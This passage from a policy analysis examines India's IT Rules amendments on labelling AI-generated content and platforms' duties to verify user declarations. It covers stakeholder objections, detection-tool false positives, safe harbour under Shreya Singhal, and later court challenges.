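IT for Change also wanted AI generators kept out of the IT Rules, but for a different reason. It feared that providers could claim safe harbour for their own models' output merely by adding labels and metadata. It argued that this would be unjustified because developers shape the output through their choices about training data, model design and testing, whatever the user types. It asked MeitY to expressly exclude these services from safe harbour.

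Section 79 already makes it difficult for a company to claim safe harbour for a video its model composes, because the company would struggle to show that it doesn't select or modify what it transmits. This is a problem for MeitY too, because the IT Rules work mainly through the threat of losing safe harbour. A company with no safe harbour for its model's output has little to lose under section 79 by omitting the label. The separate law that IT for Change wanted could set its own penalties. Krishnan didn't rule out such a law, but said in January that the time for it had not come.

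BSA and WITNESS disagreed about how to divide the duty among companies. If a developer licensed an image model to a travel website whose customers used it to make posters, BSA would have placed the transparency obligations on the website and exempted the developer. WITNESS would have made developers, deployers and intermediaries share responsibility for keeping provenance signals intact, but protected intermediaries from liability if nobody had attached a signal.

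WITNESS's division of responsibility better matches what each company can do. The developer can build a watermark into the model's output, and the website controls what its customers see. BSA was right that a developer can't supervise every place its output is later displayed, but its exemption would also have covered marks that the developer is best placed to add. But WITNESS's wording would have named developers and deployers in the IT Rules, so it is open to SFLC.in's objection that the Rules cannot reach beyond intermediaries.

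### The final label rule and the April 2026 proposal

The final rules contain no percentage. They require a visual label to have "prominent visibility in the visual display" (ThePrint, *Govt pitches continuous on-screen label for AI-generated content, extends public feedback deadline*, 2026). For audio, they require a "prominently prefixed audio disclosure" (Mishra, Narain and Chowdhury, *Feedback on the Draft Information Technology*, 2026). A three-hour podcast therefore needs an announcement at the start, rather than the 18 minutes of disclosure that a 10 per cent rule would require.

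The final rules dropped the percentage, as BSA had asked, but did not grant its main request. The draft had offered a nominal choice between a label and metadata, whereas the final rules require both, as the technology trade association CCIA explains in *India's 2026 AI- and Content-Related Amendments to IT Rules* (2026). Requiring both is closer to WITNESS's combination of visible signs and embedded data. The metadata duty applies only "to the extent technically feasible", which partly meets the objections from SFLC.in and IGAP about permanence.

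The metadata must also identify the intermediary's "computer resource" that made the content. Mishra and colleagues objected that the term could mean the AI model, the servers or the software interface through which customers reach the model. They added that the provenance chain can still break when a user moves a file to another platform, even if the original service broke no rules.

On 21 April 2026, 60 days after the final rules took effect, MeitY proposed replacing "prominent visibility" with a "continuous and clearly visible display" throughout the content's duration. A label shown only in the opening seconds of a video would no longer be enough. Devdiscourse's *Government Proposes Tightened IT Rules to Combat AI Misuse* reports that the ministry cited insufficient compliance with the existing wording. Sixty days is a short time to judge compliance, particularly as platforms had only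 ten days to prepare.

The October draft fixed a label's size but not how long it must stay on a video. The April proposal specifies how long, but Mishra and colleagues objected that it sets no size, proportions or position, which would make compliance a matter of opinion. They added that a persistent label could hide a good part of a short vertical video. They also noted that the metadata requirement has a feasibility condition but the visual label requirement does not, and asked MeitY either to add one or to publish minimum technical specifications.

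SFLC.in (2026) repeated its doubts about labels that nobody can suppress and asked MeitY to specify standards in line with C2PA. Such standards would help with provenance data but would not settle how large an on-screen label should be. IFF objected that platforms may lose control of content once users download, alter or repost it, according to CADE's *Indian digital rights group criticises latest proposed changes to IT Rules*. IFF also criticised MeitY for changing the proposals during the consultation. It said that more than 5,000 people had commented by the deadline, but the consultation covered a package of amendments, so the number is a poor guide to opinion on the label.

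An official told Hindustan Times in August that the ministry may first notify another part of that package, a rule requiring intermediaries to follow its advisories, guidelines and standard operating procedures (*MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances*, 2026). The continuous label would then remain a proposal. Its wording could also matter less, because MeitY could try to prescribe a size or duration through a binding guideline, provided the guideline was consistent with the Act and the existing rules.

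## Objections to user declarations and platform verification

Rule 3(3) applied to the tools that produce SGI, whereas rule 4(1A) applied to the large platforms where people post it. A person close to IAMAI told Hindustan Times that rule 4(1A) was the part of the draft that most worried big social media companies. It would have required them to check what users said about their uploads, and they could have lost their safe harbour if they failed.

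### What rule 4(1A) required

Before an upload appeared, an SSMI had to:

1. require the user to declare whether it was SGI
2. use "reasonable and appropriate technical measures", such as automated tools, to verify the answer, taking into account the content's nature, format and source
3. label the content clearly and prominently if the declaration or the check confirmed that it was synthetic.

Under a proviso, a platform that "knowingly permitted, promoted, or failed to act upon" SGI that broke the rules would be deemed to have failed in its due diligence. An explanation added that platforms were responsible for taking "reasonable and proportionate" measures to verify declarations "and to ensure" that no SGI was published without a declaration or label. This could mean that platforms only had to take reasonable measures towards both goals, or that they had to guarantee that no undeclared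 or unlabelled SGI was published.

The rule's operative text covers "any information" that users display, upload or publish on the platform, and is not limited to public posts. Banerjee understood it to cover only public posts, and welcomed this on privacy grounds. WITNESS asked MeitY for strong safeguards for encrypted communications.

IT for Change pointed out that people who use synthetic content to manipulate others are unlikely to declare it. Honest users may also answer wrongly if they don't understand the definition, or if they share a deepfake they believe is real. The rule's value therefore depended mostly on the technical check.

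### Whether platforms can check a declaration

IAMAI told the ministry that verifying declarations on every post was neither technically feasible nor legally sound, as Sharma reported. Aryan quotes it as also calling mandatory labels "premature" because the technology was not yet "reliable, interoperable, or privacy-preserving".

IGAP said a tool can check a file by looking for inconsistencies that suggest manipulation or by reading its provenance metadata. According to Storyboard18, IGAP considered both methods unreliable, costly and prone to false positives, and warned that checking at this scale could overwhelm platforms' resources. DSCI objected that the draft didn't define "reasonable and appropriate technical measures", so a platform couldn't know in advance whether its system was good enough.

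WITNESS runs a rapid response service that analyses suspected deepfakes, and has developed TRIED, a benchmark for detection tools. It told MeitY that detection tools perform inconsistently across files, formats and contexts, and produce false positives and false negatives.

WITNESS also argued that a detector can flag the use of AI without showing what the AI was used for. A journalist may use AI to restore a damaged recording, and a forger may use it to fabricate a minister's speech. A detector that correctly finds AI in both files gives the platform no reason to treat them differently, so better accuracy would not solve this problem.

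WITNESS gave the ministry no error rates, but even an accurate detector can produce many wrong flags when most uploads are authentic. Suppose users upload a million files, 5 per cent of them synthetic, and a tool catches 95 per cent of the synthetic files but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the authentic ones. It flags 47,500 of the 50,000 synthetic files and 47,500 of the 950,000 authentic files, so half of its flags are wrong. The table shows how the result changes with the share of synthetic uploads for the same tool.

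| Synthetic share of uploads | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 9,500 | 49,500 | 84 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 47,500 | 47,500 | 50 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 190,000 | 40,000 | 17 per cent |

Honest declarations make this problem worse for the uploads that still need checking. If users in the 5 per cent case declare 40,000 of the 50,000 synthetic files, the other 10,000 remain among the 960,000 uploads that users say are authentic. The tool would flag 9,500 of those synthetic files and 47,500 genuine ones, so about 83 per cent of its flags would be mistaken.

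The tool would also probably miss many of the most deliberate fakes because, as IT for Change noted, bad-faith users keep developing ways to evade detection. A platform could reduce the damage by sending flagged files to human reviewers, but in the original example they would have to review 95,000 files for every million uploads.

### Shreya Singhal and "actual knowledge"

The main legal objection concerned section 79(3)(b) of the IT Act. Under this provision, an intermediary loses safe harbour if it has "actual knowledge" that someone is using material on its service to commit an unlawful act and does not promptly remove the material. In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an intermediary gains actual knowledge only through a court order or a government notification, not through a user's complaint. The Court reasoned that companies such as Google and Facebook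 would otherwise have to judge which of millions of requests were legitimate.

DSCI argued that verifying declarations and keeping unlabelled SGI offline amounted to pre-screening, which might conflict with this ruling. In *Twin amendments to India's IT Rules*, a Bar and Bench column, the lawyer Shivam Jadaun argued that the draft replaced actual knowledge with "constructive knowledge", which treats a platform as if it knew what it should have found out. Jadaun also thought the rule created a general duty of surveillance. A comment in Law School Policy Review (2025) likewise described the platform duties as proactive monitoring inconsistent with the judgment.

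However, the holding doesn't directly rule out a labelling duty, because the Court was interpreting a duty to remove unlawful material. Rule 4(1A) required a label even on lawful material, and a platform can label a video as synthetic without deciding whether it breaks the law. MeitY could also argue that the labelling duty belongs to the separate due diligence condition in section 79(2).

The Court's reasoning is harder for MeitY to avoid. Under the draft, a platform had to judge every upload without any order, and risked losing the same protection if it failed. This was partly a question of fact, but the draft's definition also made the platform decide what "reasonably appears" authentic. The duty could also restrict publication. If the explanation required platforms to guarantee that no unlabelled SGI was published, a platform unsure about a lawful video would have to withhold it or label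 it anyway.

Rule 4(4) already allowed for screening, but only for a few kinds of extreme material rather than everything users post. DSCI proposed keeping the existing system, in which platforms act after receiving notice. This would remove most of the conflict with *Shreya Singhal*, but a deepfake could spread without a label until someone reported it.

### From liability to over-labelling and removal

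According to Deepfake Watch, IFF argued that the "deemed failure" standard would push platforms into general monitoring and excessive removal. SFLC.in thought the words "failed to act upon" would lead platforms to over-monitor and pre-censor posts. Jadaun similarly argued that platforms would have an incentive to remove content.

The word "knowingly" weakens this objection, because it most naturally applies to all three verbs in the proviso. On that reading, a platform that missed a deepfake would not have failed in its due diligence. But the draft didn't say whether a detector's score counts as knowledge. If a tool gives a video a 70 per cent chance of being synthetic and the platform publishes it unlabelled, a court might find that the platform knew. The safest policy would be to label everything the tool flags, even if half the flags are wrong, because the draft didn't penalise platforms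 for labelling genuine videos as synthetic.

Banerjee's submission for CUTS International illustrates the harm with the example of a citizen journalist who uploads a genuine video of a protest or of police misconduct. The platform's algorithm wrongly flags the video, perhaps because of poor video quality, compression or on-screen text. The platform then labels it as AI-generated or blocks it pending review, and the journalist struggles to appeal. A false label could be as damaging as removal here, because it gives anyone who wants to dismiss the evidence a reason to call it fake.

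The draft's proviso to rule 3(1)(b) added to the incentive to remove content. It would have protected platforms' safe harbour when they removed the kinds of harmful material listed in that rule, either as part of "reasonable efforts" or in response to a user's grievance. Platforms had good reason to want this protection, since one condition of safe harbour is that they do not select or modify what they transmit.

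CUTS described the proviso as protecting removals made "in good faith" and criticised that phrase as unclear, but the phrase was not in the draft. CUTS's underlying concern still applies, because the draft set no test for a platform's motives and no procedure for reviewing its decisions. The proviso covered only the listed kinds of content, so it might not have protected a platform that removed a lawful video by mistake. But that would not have given the uploader a way to get the video back.

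WITNESS was prepared to keep the proviso if MeitY narrowed the definition and deleted rule 2(1A). It proposed that platforms, where feasible, tell users why they removed a post, offer an appeal and publish the number of removals and the reasons for them. Its wording would protect platforms that acted in good faith on "verified grievances", but not a platform that removed a sexual deepfake before anyone complained.

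CUTS's safeguards would have let platforms remove urgent material immediately, as long as they notified the user afterwards. CUTS also wanted human review before a platform relied on an automated flag, records of the reasons for each removal, and a clear statement that platforms should not base decisions on informal government pressure. Human review would probably have saved the protest video, but it would also have been the most expensive of these safeguards.

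### The case for platform duties

CUTS supported rule 4(1A) despite these risks. Banerjee argued that deepfakes go viral on large platforms, which also have some of the most advanced AI and the resources to use it. CUTS's hopeful example is an election video in which a candidate appears to make inflammatory remarks. The uploader lies about the video or doesn't know it is fake, but the platform detects the manipulation and labels the video before the false story spreads.

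Banerjee read "reasonable" measures as a flexible standard under which a platform must have a sensible system but can adjust its checks to the risk and need not catch everything. CUTS suggested starting with deepfake videos and leaving AI-generated text until detection improves. It also suggested asking for a declaration only when the system flags an upload as possibly AI-generated, which would spare most users a repetitive question. But the draft required a declaration for every upload, so MeitY would have had to rewrite the rule.

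CUTS also suggested scanning videos from new accounts thoroughly and trusting established news outlets more. This would save computing power, but it would concentrate mistakes on people like the citizen journalist in CUTS's own example. Its case for the rule therefore depends on its demand for notice and a chance to respond before a label appears. Giving notice and waiting for a response would also slow the labelling of real deepfakes, and CUTS did not explain how a platform could do this and still act before a video goes viral.

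IT for Change accepted detection tools but thought they were not enough. It worried that platforms could use imperfect detection as an excuse, by running the required software and then disclaiming responsibility for what spread. It asked for further duties on SSMIs:

- "Circuit breakers" that slow the spread of harmful synthetic content in stages, with stricter limits on accounts that repeatedly share it.
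- Regular assessments and audits of how recommendation algorithms amplify harmful content, with public summaries and plans to correct problems.
- Trained human moderators who understand the language and local context.

Circuit breakers are more practical than checking every upload because a platform can concentrate on the few posts that spread quickly. Moderators could then consider whether a post is false or harmful, which a detector can't determine. But limiting a post's reach also restricts speech, and a protest video can spread as quickly as a deepfake. IT for Change recognised that people could misuse reporting systems against dissenters from marginalised groups, and saw human review as a protection against this.

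### The final platform duties and later challenges

According to Hogan Lovells, the final rules keep the declaration, the technical check, the label and the deemed-failure clause. The narrower definition reduces platforms' work because they no longer have to check text. But the exemption for routine editing makes WITNESS's point about purpose more important. Detecting AI in a video doesn't show whether someone used it to reduce noise, which is exempt, or to change what a speaker said.

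WITNESS's *India's Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026) welcomed the narrower definition and the end of the 10 per cent label. It objected that the rules still rely on unreliable detection and offer no process for correcting mistakes, notifying users or hearing appeals. It also warned of the "liar's dividend", in which people use the existence of deepfakes to dismiss genuine evidence.

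Tech Policy Press' *India bets on AI detection* (2026) described India as the first country to make platforms' legal protection depend on whether their detection tools work. This slightly overstates the rule, because platforms must take appropriate measures, and the deemed-failure clause still refers to what a platform knowingly did. A platform with a reasonable system that missed a deepfake would have a good defence.

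The final rules also shortened the deadlines for removing content and handling complaints. Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI generated content* lists the changes, and WITNESS says the two-hour limit is for intimate imagery.

| Duty | Earlier limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| Comply with a lawful removal order | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Act on complaints about intimate imagery | 24 hours | 2 hours |
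| Act on other urgent complaints | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Resolve other grievances | 15 days | 7 days |

The three-hour limit applies to all unlawful content, whether or not it is synthetic. It fits the wording of *Shreya Singhal* because the three hours still run from a court or government order. The Week's *From draft to notification* (2026) argued that the shorter deadline still changes how the system works in practice, because a platform has little time to question an order that seems mistaken or too broad. IFF argued more forcefully, in the statement NewsClick published, that the deadlines rule out meaningful human review. WITNESS accepted fast removal for child abuse material and intimate images, but objected to applying the same limit to a defamation complaint.

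Another change departs further from the judgment. According to Bar and Bench, intermediaries must act expeditiously when they become aware of violations involving synthetically generated information, even if they discover them on their own, so they can have a duty to act without any order.

IFF complained that MeitY never put the prohibitions in rule 3(3)(a)(i) to consultation. The rule creates a duty to block unlawful SGI, including content that violates any law in force. IFF feared that the rule's bans on false documents and deceptive depictions could cover legitimate document preparation and satire. WITNESS objected that platforms would have to screen for any breach of Indian law before publication. It wanted to limit such filtering to known child abuse material and similar categories where detection is well established.

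Both groups also opposed a new provision on disclosing a user's identity to a complainant who claims to be a victim. IFF described disclosure as mandatory. WITNESS read the provision as allowing disclosure "in accordance with applicable law", but still wanted a court to authorise it, because complainants could use disclosure to unmask journalists or activists.

The February 2026 amendments also rewrote rule 4(4), a change the October draft had not proposed. SSMIs must now use automated tools to find and block content identical to material they have already restricted under legal orders. On 19 November 2026, the Delhi High Court issued notice in a case about automated blocking. The petitioner, the legal news site LiveLaw (2026), wants Instagram to restore two reels about Supreme Court proceedings.

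Less than a week later, an official of the Indian Youth Congress, the youth wing of the opposition Congress party, challenged rule 4(4) in the same court. According to *Youth Congress moves Delhi High Court alleging Meta using Rahul Gandhi's name* (Jha, 2026), the petition alleges that Meta used opposition leader Rahul Gandhi's name and photographs as keywords for blocking posts. The affected posts included birthday wishes and a wedding invitation. If the allegation is true, Meta's system blocked far more than identical copies. The petition doesn't target rule 4(1A), but it raises a similar concern about automated mistakes that users can't effectively contest.

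In October, Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026) reported a High Court ruling that the authorities must notify people affected by takedown orders, even though the rules don't require it. The court called such notice essential to natural justice. WITNESS and CUTS had asked for notice when platforms remove content themselves, and CUTS also wanted it when they label content. The ruling concerned government orders, so it doesn't settle whether a platform must notify a user before marking a genuine video as synthetic.
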